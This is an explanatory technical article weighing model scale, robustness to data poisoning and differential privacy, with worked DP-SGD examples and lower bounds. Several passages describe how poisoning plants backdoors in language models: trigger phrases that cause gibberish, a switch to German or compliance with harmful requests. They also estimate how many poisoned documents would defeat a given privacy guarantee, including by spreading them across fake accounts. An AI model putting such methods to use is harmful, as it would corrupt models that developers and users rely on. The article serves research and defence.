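# Model scale, robustness to data poisoning and differential privacy: can large models have all three?

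## Model size, poisoned data and differential privacy: the basic ideas

Large AI models learn from text, images and records that millions of people produce, which creates two security problems. Some contributors plant malicious data to change how the model behaves, which is called data poisoning. The data may also contain information that the model should not reveal. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical guarantee against such leaks. Developers also want their models to be large, because larger models have generally been more accurate. It is still an open question whether one model can be large and accurate, resist poisoned data and give its contributors differential privacy at the same time.

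Large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the parameter count, d, measures a model's scale. Developers have little choice but to train these models on text such as emails, posts and chat messages. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a billion people typing 300 words a day produce a hundred times more text in a decade than all books contain. Half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media conversations. Fake accounts are common on social media, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019 alone. Developers cannot vet every author, and the honest authors did not write their private messages for publication.

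El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from how models train that a developer must give up a significant amount of accuracy to make a model secure.

### Training as repeated averaging

A model starts with more or less random parameters. For each training example, the developer's software computes a gradient: a list of d numbers, one per parameter, which together point in the direction that would make the model's error on that example grow fastest. The software averages the gradients of a batch of B examples and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

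θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_B for the gradients and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times. An example influences the model only through its gradient, which is averaged with the others. A poisoner therefore has to change those averages, and anyone trying to recover a private message from the model relies on the averages' lasting effects on the parameters.

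This is why so much of the theory concerns averages rather than neural networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show the connection with a standard example. Suppose each user n holds a vector xₙ, and the error on that user's data is the squared distance between θ and xₙ. The best θ is then the average of all the users' vectors. A training method that works for every learning problem must therefore work for averages too. If no method can compute averages accurately while preserving privacy or resisting poisoned data, no fully general training method can do so either.

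The argument is strong against general-purpose guarantees but weaker against any particular language model, because a method that fails on the worst learning problem may do well on ordinary text. The theory also usually lets an attacker submit any vector, while a person who posts text online controls the gradient only indirectly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that the two kinds of attacker are equally dangerous in some simple models, such as logistic regression, but the proof assumes a convex error surface (roughly, one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have.

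### What poisoning is for

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An attacker may want to lower the model's overall quality. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on junk emails containing words from legitimate ones, and the filter began to block real mail. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal this kind of damage. Other attackers want to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting its other answers.

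A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. It is harder to notice because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The BadNets attack of 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier put any image with that patch into a class the attacker had chosen. In a language model the trigger can be a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted triggers that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

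Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. For the language switch, this is the share of outputs that change to German when the trigger is present. Researchers also measure clean accuracy, here the share of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both numbers to be high.

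The size of an attack can also be measured in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned records, and the poison rate is their share of all training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same poison count becomes a lower poison rate as models grow. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for their model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Training on more text protects the developer only if an attack's success depends on the rate, because the attacker must then write more poisoned text as the training data grows. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough at both model sizes, which suggests that success depends on the count.

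A method is robust to poisoning if the damage poisoners can do is limited. In the version that most proofs use, N people each send a vector, f of them are poisoners, and the method's output must stay within a stated distance of the average of the honest people's vectors, whatever the poisoners send. A single poisoner is enough to make the plain average fail. If 999 people send 1 and one person sends −1,000,000, the average is about −999, while the median is still 1. Real gradients, however, have billions of entries, and honest people's data differ, which makes it easier for a careful poisoner to pass as an honest person with unusual data.

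### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) also limits influence, but it does so for every record, honest or not. The training algorithm A must involve some randomness, so that the same data can lead to many different models. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give for machine learning, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

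P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that correctly complete the sentence "Anna's diagnosis is". The inequality keeps the chance of getting such a model nearly the same whether or not Anna's record was in the data. The model can still learn that smoking causes cancer, even if this lets someone guess something about Anna, because it would have learned that without her record.

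The small number δ is an allowance for failure. In the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record outright with probability δ, so with n records the expected number of exposures is δn. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n.

The privacy guarantee depends mostly on ε, and the dependence is exponential. The table omits δ and is calculated for an attacker who initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not.

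| ε | Largest factor by which one record can change a probability (e^ε) | Highest confidence the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An attacker learns almost nothing at ε = 0.1 but could, under the formula, become nearly certain at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues still consider any value up to 10 a reasonable target for machine learning models, though they call only values of 1 or less "strong".

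They have two arguments for this leniency. First, the usual calculation assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate step of training, but most attackers see only the final model, so the true leakage is probably lower. Second, the definition guards against someone who already knows every record in the dataset except one, and extracting unknown text from a model is much harder. In one experiment they cite, training with ε = 320, which formally guarantees almost nothing, made text extraction fifteen times less successful. But they also cite tests in which an attacker with the knowledge that the definition assumes did almost as well as the formula allows. An ε of 8 therefore gives good protection against common attacks but little guaranteed protection against the strongest ones.

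An ε also has no meaning until the developer has fixed the privacy unit, the data that counts as one record, which can be a single training example, a stretch of text or everything from one user. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document can spread over several sequences, and if the same sequence occurs twice, each copy counts as a separate unit. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for someone whose writing fills hundreds of sequences than it is for a single sequence.

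El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that much of the sensitive information about a person is in other people's data, so even a privacy unit that includes everything from one user does not cover it. For example, if parents write to each other about a child's health, protecting each parent's messages separately does not fully protect the child.

Poisoning cannot break a correctly implemented DP guarantee. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) notes that a training record stays protected even if an attacker controls some or all of the others. DP also limits how much a single poisoned record can change the model, though this limit loosens quickly as the attacker adds more records, according to a rule called group privacy.

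### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues set out in the same paper. It changes the averaging step by shortening every gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C, keeping its direction, and adding random noise to the sum. Ten years later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the algorithm with essentially the same formulas.

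Consider a model with only two parameters and a batch of three examples, one of them an outlier. Let C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Honest 2 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.71 | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Outlier | (−6, −8) | 10 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Sum | (−4.8, −7.4) | 8.8 | (0.6, −0.2) |

Without clipping, the outlier dominates the step. The honest gradients average (0.6, 0.3), but the average of all three is about (−1.6, −2.5), roughly the opposite direction. Clipping divides the outlier by ten and leaves the two honest gradients unchanged.

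The algorithm then adds random noise to each coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Suppose σ = 1 and the draw is (0.9, −0.4). The noisy sum is (1.5, −0.6), and dividing by three gives (0.5, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.05, 0.02).

The privacy comes from clipping and noise together. Removing any one example from the batch shifts the clipped sum by a vector of length at most 1, and the noise is about that large, so an observer who sees only the noisy sum cannot easily tell whether the example was there. Without clipping, one example could shift the sum by any amount, and no amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

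Each training step reveals a little about the data, and an accounting procedure adds up this privacy loss. Sampling batches at random keeps the total down because each example is used in only a few of the steps. Abadi and colleagues calculate the loss for a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, where each batch holds 1% of the data. Their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gives about 9.34 for the same training because its bound is looser.

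### Clipping as a defence, and the price of noise

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether poisoned examples resemble the outlier in the table. They trained small models on pictures of clothing and added either mislabelled blends of coats and dresses or images with a white square in the corner as a trigger. The poisoned examples had longer gradients than the clean ones, and the gradients pointed in different directions. The gap in length widened when the attacker poisoned a model that had already learned the clean data, because the clean examples then produced only small gradients. Shortening long gradients should therefore reduce the influence of poisoned examples more than that of clean ones.

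Clipping shortens long gradients without changing their direction, so the outlier in the worked step still flipped the sign of the second coordinate, from 0.6 in the honest sum to −0.2. Ten poisoned examples whose gradients point the same way can again add up to a length of 10. Clipping also does not change poisoned gradients that are already short. According to NIST, clipping and DP may weaken attacks by participants who send poisoned updates, but they do not stop them completely and usually lower accuracy.

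The loss of accuracy comes largely from the noise. In the example, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.33 per coordinate, while the clipped average is only (0.2, −0.07), so the step is mostly random. A larger batch reduces this noise, because the algorithm adds noise once to the sum and then divides by the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, track the noise that remains after this division, which they call the noise-batch ratio, and treat it as a better guide than the noise multiplier to how well a model learns.

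Scale and privacy conflict because the noise goes into every coordinate, so its length grows with the square root of d, while a clipped gradient is never longer than C, however many parameters the model has. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise on the sum has a length of about 1.4 for two parameters and about 32,000 for a billion. Only an enormous batch can make that much noise small relative to the summed gradients. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences on average, and its noise multiplier was 0.61, which puts the noise in each averaged gradient at roughly 4% of the clipping length. Length is a crude measure of harm, since much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect the model's output.

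Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. The best private image classifier that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of, trained from scratch on ImageNet with ε = 8, was right 32.4% of the time, while the same network trained without privacy reached 76.8%. They nonetheless think that with enough data and computation a private model can often come close to a non-private one. If so, some of the lost accuracy can be recovered with more data and computing power, and what remains depends on how much of each the developer has.

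### Who sees the raw data

All of this assumes that whoever runs the training may look at the individual gradients. In this trusted-trainer setting, also called central DP, one party holds everyone's raw data, adds the noise and protects only what it releases. According to a NIST explainer, this arrangement needs the least noise, but people often want differential privacy because they distrust the data collector.

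In the untrusted-server setting, participants keep their data and add noise to whatever they send, so the server never receives a clean gradient. Local DP, the version that protects each message on its own, requires much more noise in total. If a million participants each add noise of a given size to their own vectors, much of it cancels in the average, but the result is still a thousand times noisier than if a trusted trainer had added noise of that size once, to the sum. Cryptography can remove much of this extra noise by ensuring that the server receives only a total, so each participant needs to add far less.

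Whether the trainer is trusted also affects how it can defend against poisoning. A trusted trainer can inspect gradients, clip them and discard suspicious ones before adding any noise. An untrusted server must search for outliers among vectors that are already noisy, or sees only their total. It may also face Byzantine participants, who ignore the protocol and send whatever they like. Results about privacy and robustness differ sharply between the two settings, and a theorem that is true in one can be false in the other.

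### Proofs, experiments and released models

A theorem can cover every attack within its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented, and can treat scale, poisoning and privacy in one formula. The usual weakness is the assumptions. An impossibility proof may depend on worst-case data that real people would never produce, and a proof that a method works may assume convexity or that honest participants all have similar data.

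Controlled experiments test real networks. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, varying the model size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents so that they could separate the effect of each. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with differential privacy, at 18 levels of noise. But neither experiment combined deliberate poisoning with differential privacy. Most studies in the field vary two of the three properties and hold the third fixed, so combining their results means assuming that the third would not have changed them. Experiments also cover only the attacks researchers tried, and later attacks may be more effective.

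An advantage of testing a released model is that it was trained at full scale on real data. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, checked whether it would continue them from memory, and detected no memorised text. They tested one model at one privacy setting, so the result doesn't show how memorisation varies with model size or ε. A model can also pass a memorisation test and still contain a backdoor.

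## Lower bounds that grow with model size

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their pessimism on two theorems that limit how accurate an average can be, one when it is differentially private and the other when poisoners contribute to it. In both cases, the best achievable accuracy seems to fall as models grow. Each theorem addresses privacy or poisoning alone, so neither covers private training on poisoned data.

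Extending the argument from averages to language models requires several more claims about data and models. Trusted text is scarce. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and supplied only 4% of PaLM's training data, and books supplied another 13%. Users also disagree. They finish the sentence "vaccines are" in different ways, and would still do so however much text each of them wrote. A model that captures these differences learns about individual users, and a poisoner can pass as one of them.

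They also claim that accurate models must be large and must memorise their training data. They base the claim about size on Turing's remark that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, and suppose that conversation needs 1% of them, which would mean 10¹³ parameters. Their case for memorisation is much better than their case for size, which is weak because far smaller language models now converse fluently.

### Why rare cases call for memorisation

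The argument comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and it concerns classifiers, which attach a label to each input. A training algorithm memorises an example's label if the model gets the example right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Formally, the amount of memorisation is

P[correct, trained with the example] − P[correct, trained without it]

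Suppose a set of n photographs contains one picture of an unusual owl, labelled "bird". Such owls may make up about 1/n of all the pictures the model will ever classify, in which case learning from this one will improve its accuracy. Or the picture may be an outlier that will never recur. One example is not enough to tell which. The best policy is to memorise the picture in either case, because memorising an outlier reduces accuracy by almost nothing, while ignoring a real but rare type reduces it by about 1/n.

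The loss from one owl is tiny, but natural data contain many such cases. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 types of input and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their type. An algorithm that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten labels.

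Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. If k labels are equally likely for a lone example, a private model predicts the correct one with probability at most e^ε/k + δ. For ten labels and a negligible δ, this bound is 11% at ε = 0.1, 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Above ε ≈ 2.3 it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the model. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to strong privacy, but it barely constrains a model at ε = 8 unless the model has to choose among thousands of equally plausible answers.

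Differential privacy increases error more for smaller groups. In another of Feldman's calculations, with ε ≈ 1.8, it adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

The argument also applies to poisoning. Some defences guarantee that no single example can change any prediction by much, and Feldman points out that such a guarantee limits memorisation too. According to *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), mislabelled examples are "statistically indistinguishable" during training from useful examples of rare groups. A developer must therefore either discard lone, odd examples, including useful ones such as the owls, or keep them and let in some poison.

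Experiments support the theory in part. Feldman and Zhang confirmed it for image classifiers, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets, and warns that memorisation may hurt when many labels are wrong. Memorising a label also differs from memorising a text. Even if a model needs one person's email to learn what a rare word means, it may not need to be able to recite the email.

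### The limit on private averages

The noise in DP-SGD grows with √d. Kattis and Nikolov (2016) proved in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* that, in the worst case, no differentially private algorithm can reduce this noise by more than a constant factor.

Suppose N people each hold a vector with d entries and a length of at most Δ, and an algorithm publishes an (ε, δ)-private estimate of the average. In the version that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give, there is always some set of vectors for which

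expected squared error ≥ c · s(ε, δ) · dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

Here c is a constant and s is a factor that does not fall as privacy gets stronger. If we ignore c, s and the logarithm, the squared error is at least of order dΔ²/N².

The dependence on d comes from a simpler problem, in which a survey asks the same group of people d yes-or-no questions and publishes the share who answered yes to each. Each question corresponds, in effect, to one parameter of a model. A single share reveals little about anyone, but publishing very accurate shares for very many questions can reveal information about individuals. Earlier work had shown that a private survey with a typical error of α needs on the order of √d/α people. Kattis and Nikolov proved their bound by showing that the general averaging problem contains a scaled copy of this survey problem.

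When the vectors may lie anywhere within distance Δ of zero, their original theorem has no logarithm, so its bound is slightly stronger than the later version's. But it holds only while the error is below some fixed fraction of Δ. The error cannot keep growing relative to Δ, because an algorithm can always ignore the data and output zero, which is perfectly private and never wrong by more than Δ. The formula therefore stops applying once √d is comparable to N.

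El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that Δ grows like √d, as it does if each of the d entries has a typical size of about 1. The squared error becomes d²/N², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more people than parameters, which for a trillion-parameter model would exceed the world's population.

### The limit on robust averages

If f of the N people are poisoners, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the honest people's average with a squared error much below

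(f / (N − f))² · Δ²

The proof needs only one direction and two explanations that fit the same data. In an example with ten people, one of them a poisoner, and Δ = 1, nine people send −1 and one sends +1.

1. In one story, the person who sent +1 is the poisoner. The nine honest people all sent −1, so the correct answer is −1.
2. In the other story, the poisoner is one of the nine who sent −1. The honest people are the remaining eight and the one who sent +1, so the correct answer is (−8 + 1)/9, or about −0.78.
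3. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers either way, so it must give the same answer in both stories.
4. The two correct answers are 2/9 apart. Wherever the algorithm puts its answer, it is wrong by at least 1/9 in one of the stories. The safest choice is the midpoint, −8/9.

With N people and f poisoners, the gap is 2fΔ/(N − f), and the lower bound is half of that, fΔ/(N − f). More computing power would not help, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell the scenarios apart.

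Both stories must be believable, which requires heterogeneity among honest users. If the developer knew that honest people always send nearly the same vector, the second story would be impossible and the +1 would be an obvious fake. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this, and cite several proofs that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. They add that such training is "intuitively" private, because removing one user would hardly change the result. That intuition is not a guarantee, since DP has to hold for every possible dataset, including one in which a user is unusual. Their main reply to these proofs is that real users are not alike, so theorems that assume they are can mislead.

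### How large is a squared error of a million?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the robustness theorem with an example in which one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters. If Δ = √d, then Δ² is 10¹². The factor (f/(N − f))² is about 10⁻⁶, so the squared error is at least about 10⁶.

A squared error of 10⁶ can be small relative to the vectors themselves. It is an error of length 1,000, which is 0.1% of the largest possible vector length, a million. Spread evenly over the parameters, the error is 0.001 for each, where a typical entry has size 1.

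The choice of Δ also matters. A developer can clip every vector to length 1, as in DP-SGD, which makes Δ = 1 for a model of any size. The table gives the smallest error, measured as a length, that each theorem allows when one in a thousand of a billion people is malicious. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε.

| Parameters | Private average, Δ = √d | Private average, Δ = 1 | Robust average, Δ = √d | Robust average, Δ = 1 |
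|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

After clipping, the lower bound for robust averages no longer depends on the model's size, d. It grew with d only because of the assumption about Δ. The lower bound for private averages still grows as √d, so the case for a real conflict with scale is stronger for privacy than for robustness.

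Whether an error of 0.001 matters depends on the length of the true average. If a million honest people send unit vectors that mostly agree, their average has a length near 1 and the error is negligible. If their vectors point in unrelated directions, they nearly cancel, and the average has a length of about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. The error is then as large as the true average, and poisoners could steer a training step in any direction they want. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give reasons to expect language data to be closer to the second case. For example, each person supplies far fewer examples than the model has parameters, so even people with identical habits would produce quite different gradients. But their conclusion depends on the ratio of the error to the true average, which they do not measure for any real model.

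Clipping also distorts the average gradient, because it reduces the influence of people with long gradients, who may be the ones with rare data.

Both theorems describe worst cases, which ordinary text may never produce. A method that is both private and robust is subject to both limits, so its worst-case error is at least the larger of the two. But because the theorems are separate, they don't show that the two errors add up or multiply. Proving that requires a joint bound, which exists for distributed training with an untrusted server.

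### Gradients may use few of their dimensions

The main objection to the privacy argument is that d may be the wrong number for the formula. Older theory predicted that the error of private training would grow with √d, yet large pretrained models did well under private fine-tuning, and larger ones often did better. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) suggests this may be because most of DP-SGD's noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model's error.

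They make this precise by measuring how much of the gradient is left after removing its part in the best k directions. G_k is the largest possible leftover. They prove that if G_k shrinks faster than 1/√k, the error of DP-SGD has an upper bound that does not contain d. The proof assumes a convex error surface and does not limit how far the parameters may move. However, this bound falls more slowly than the classical one as data is added. If G_k shrinks like k^−0.6, for instance, halving the bound takes about 3.6 times as many examples, compared with twice as many under the classical formula.

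In a test on artificial data with 10,000 examples and ε = 2, the error grew with d when every direction mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when importance fell quickly from one direction to the next.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The model reached about 90% accuracy with ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They recorded the gradients over 2,000 steps, found the 100 main directions, and trained again using only the part of each gradient that lay in those directions. They still added noise to all 7 million dimensions. Accuracy was as good as before, so about 100 directions contained nearly all the gradient information the model needed to learn the task.

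This is good evidence about one small task. The strength of the gradients along successive directions fell roughly as k^−0.6, only slightly faster than the theorem requires of the leftover G_k, a related but different quantity. Li and colleagues say they have not fully verified the condition. The model had also already been trained on English, and adapting it to one task may take far fewer directions than learning a language from scratch.

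When every direction does matter, the number of parameters can be decisive. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, study private regression where d and the number of examples, n, grow in proportion. The usual bounds are useless there, because they promise nothing better than an algorithm that always outputs zero. Dwork and colleagues derive nearly exact errors instead. For one standard method, in a simplified limit with squared error and almost no regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small), the noise added for privacy raises the squared error by

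r² / (1 − r)³ · ν²

where r = d/n and ν is the strength of the noise. The multiplier on ν² is 0.014 when there are ten examples per parameter, 2 when there are two, and 810 when r = 0.9. With more parameters than examples, the error grows without limit. Regularisation prevents that explosion, and other private methods may behave differently, but the formula shows how misleading a rule of the form "error is of order d/n" can be near r = 1.

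Low effective dimension helps robustness much less. The two-story proof only needs a single line, so it works just as well in 100 dimensions as in a trillion. If the vectors are short because they span few directions, Δ is smaller, but the ratio of the error to Δ is unchanged.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues have two replies to the successes of private fine-tuning. The first is that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. DistilRoBERTa's original training text had no protection, and most of the private messages in a large model's data would be in the original training text. The second is that many experiments use a single record as the privacy unit, while the theorem uses all of one user's data. If a user repeats a secret in five records and ε = 3 for each, the basic guarantee allows the user's data to change a probability by a factor of up to e¹⁵, which is more than 3 million.

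These replies apply only partly to VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers all its training data but protects individual sequences rather than people. With ε = 2, if one person contributed five sequences, the guarantee allows their data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. The replies show that the successful models protected less than people might assume, but not that a model protecting whole users must be inaccurate. The argument for that still depends on worst-case vectors.

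### When poisoners can choose the model

A limited error in each average does not by itself mean a bad model. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) connects the two for linear and logistic regression, which are among the simplest kinds of model. It covers model scale and robustness but not privacy.

Without a defence, a single poisoner can choose a target model and ensure that training stays there if it reaches it. The poisoner adds up the honest gradients at the target and submits an example whose gradient is exactly the opposite of that sum, which makes the total gradient zero.

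Hoang considers two defences that prevent this. One is the clipped mean, the averaging step of DP-SGD without the noise. The other is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Each gradient pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, so a single huge gradient has little effect.

In high dimensions, though, the honest gradients do not pull together. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each honest gradient contributes very little in the direction that the honest data favour overall. Hoang proves that H honest examples exert a combined pull of at most 13H/√d, with high probability. The poisoners can coordinate. They submit P examples that their target model fits perfectly, which therefore have a gradient of zero there, and these hold the geometric median at zero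 with a force of up to P. If P is at least 13H/√d, the honest data cannot move the model away from the target. Rearranged, the condition is

d ≥ 169 · H² / P²

With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, H/P is 100 and the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. At one per thousand, it is 169 million. At a fixed poison rate, collecting more honest data does not raise the threshold. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the poison rate an attacker needs.

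The formula's numbers are also less alarming because the proof requires at least 6,272 · d · ln d honest examples. At 1.69 million parameters, that means about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang explains how to adapt the proof to smaller datasets, but the number of poisoned examples then has to exceed a large multiple of √H, so a small dataset needs a higher poison rate.

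The theorem shows that the target is a resting point for training, but does not prove that training from an ordinary start will reach it. It also assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and that the attacker chooses the inputs as well as the labels. By Hoang's estimate, an attacker who can only change labels is weaker by a factor of √d. Regularisation can rule out targets with very large parameters. Grouping examples by source and giving each source one vote should also help, because the average of many honest examples is more informative than any one of them. Hoang only conjectures the exact threshold for this.

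The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Hoang generated 5,000 honest examples for linear regression and varied the number of model parameters. These experiments used different defences, which take either the median or the trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values before averaging. The simulated attackers sent harmful gradients directly instead of writing poisoned examples. As models grew, their error first fell and then rose, until they did worse than an untrained model with every parameter at zero. Under the trimmed mean, just two poisons among 5,002 examples did serious damage. The best model size shrank as the number of poisons increased.

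The same U-shaped curve appeared with MNIST and FashionMNIST, standard sets of small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Hoang trained classifiers with up to a few tens of thousands of parameters on 60,000 images, with one or two poisoned gradients in each batch of 1,000, and the largest classifiers performed very poorly. With one poisoned gradient per 1,000, the theorem's threshold would be 169 million parameters. Being below the threshold therefore does not make a model safe, and attackers who only want to ruin a model or plant a backdoor may need much less poisoned data than those who want to choose every parameter.

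The effect in neural networks is less clear. Hoang argues informally that the threshold should rise in proportion to the number of classes, which for a language model is the tens of thousands of tokens it can choose from. Hoang also expects it to rise further because real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions. The fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this further rise could be large. If only 100 of the 7 million dimensions count, 13H/√d is 1.3H, and the poisoners would have to outnumber the honest contributors before this argument implied that they had control.

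## Proofs that privacy and robustness support each other under a trusted trainer

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' lower bounds treat privacy and poisoning separately. Several proofs that assume a trusted trainer cover both together and are more encouraging. A private method automatically resists some poisoning, and a robust method can be turned into a private one. How much of one property the other guarantees depends on the number of poisoned records, ε and the private method's probability of failure. Model size matters mainly because larger models need more data to be accurate.

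### From one record to many

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. To cover k poisoned records, imagine an attacker who replaces honest records one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability that training on clean data produces some particular outcome, such as a model with a working backdoor. The first replacement raises this probability to at most e^ε · P₀. The second can multiply it by e^ε again, so after k replacements

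P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P₀

This rule is group privacy. If δ is not zero, each replacement also adds δ, and later replacements multiply what earlier ones added. The additions sum to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which gives the full bound in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022):

P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table shows the factor e^(kε) on its own.

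| ε | 1 record | 10 records | 250 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.004 | 1.04 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10²¹⁷ |

At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise a probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, which is a useful limit. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At ε = 2, the limit for 250 records is a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Limiting the factor to e for 250 records requires an ε of 1/250, or 0.004.

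The strength of this guarantee depends on the privacy unit. *VaultGemma* protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens would spread over two or three of them. The 250 documents would then change 500 to 750 units, and limiting their effect to a factor of e would require an ε between 0.0013 and 0.002. With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the δ term alone passes 1 at 13 sequences, or about five to seven such documents. But if the unit is everything from one user, a single user who posts all 250 documents counts as one change, and the factor at ε = 2 is only 7.4. To get around this limit, the attacker would have to spread the documents over many accounts, which is not hard on a platform where fake accounts are common.

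Applying the one-record guarantee k times also overstates what k records can do in DP-SGD, because batches are drawn at random and the poisoned records rarely land in the same one. If each batch holds 1% of the data, about 90% of batches contain none of a given ten records. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) uses this to calculate the privacy loss of the whole group directly. Applying the guarantee k times also requires an extremely small δ for each record to get a reasonable δ for the group. According to *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024), this sometimes made the TensorFlow Privacy software return ε = ∞. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) set the noise directly for groups of 8 to 64 records and trained more accurate models with the same group guarantee. Those groups are still much smaller than the 500 or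 more sequences in the example above.

### The least an attacker must do

An attacker usually has a broader goal than making one outcome more likely. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) lets the attacker define a cost, which is any non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. It could be the squared distance to a target model, or the model's error on inputs that the attacker wants labeled a certain way. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the training algorithm but not the random noise.

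If J is the expected cost after training on clean data, then with k poisoned records and δ = 0 the expected cost is still at least e^(−kε) · J. The proof writes the expected cost as a sum of probabilities (the chance that the cost exceeds each possible level) and applies group privacy to each of them. To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · log τ

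records, where log is the natural logarithm. A tenfold cut takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 but only 2 at ε = 2. For a thousandfold cut, the minimum is 70 records at ε = 0.1 and 4 at ε = 2.

These are minimums, and a real attack may need far more. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks achieved less than the bound allows.

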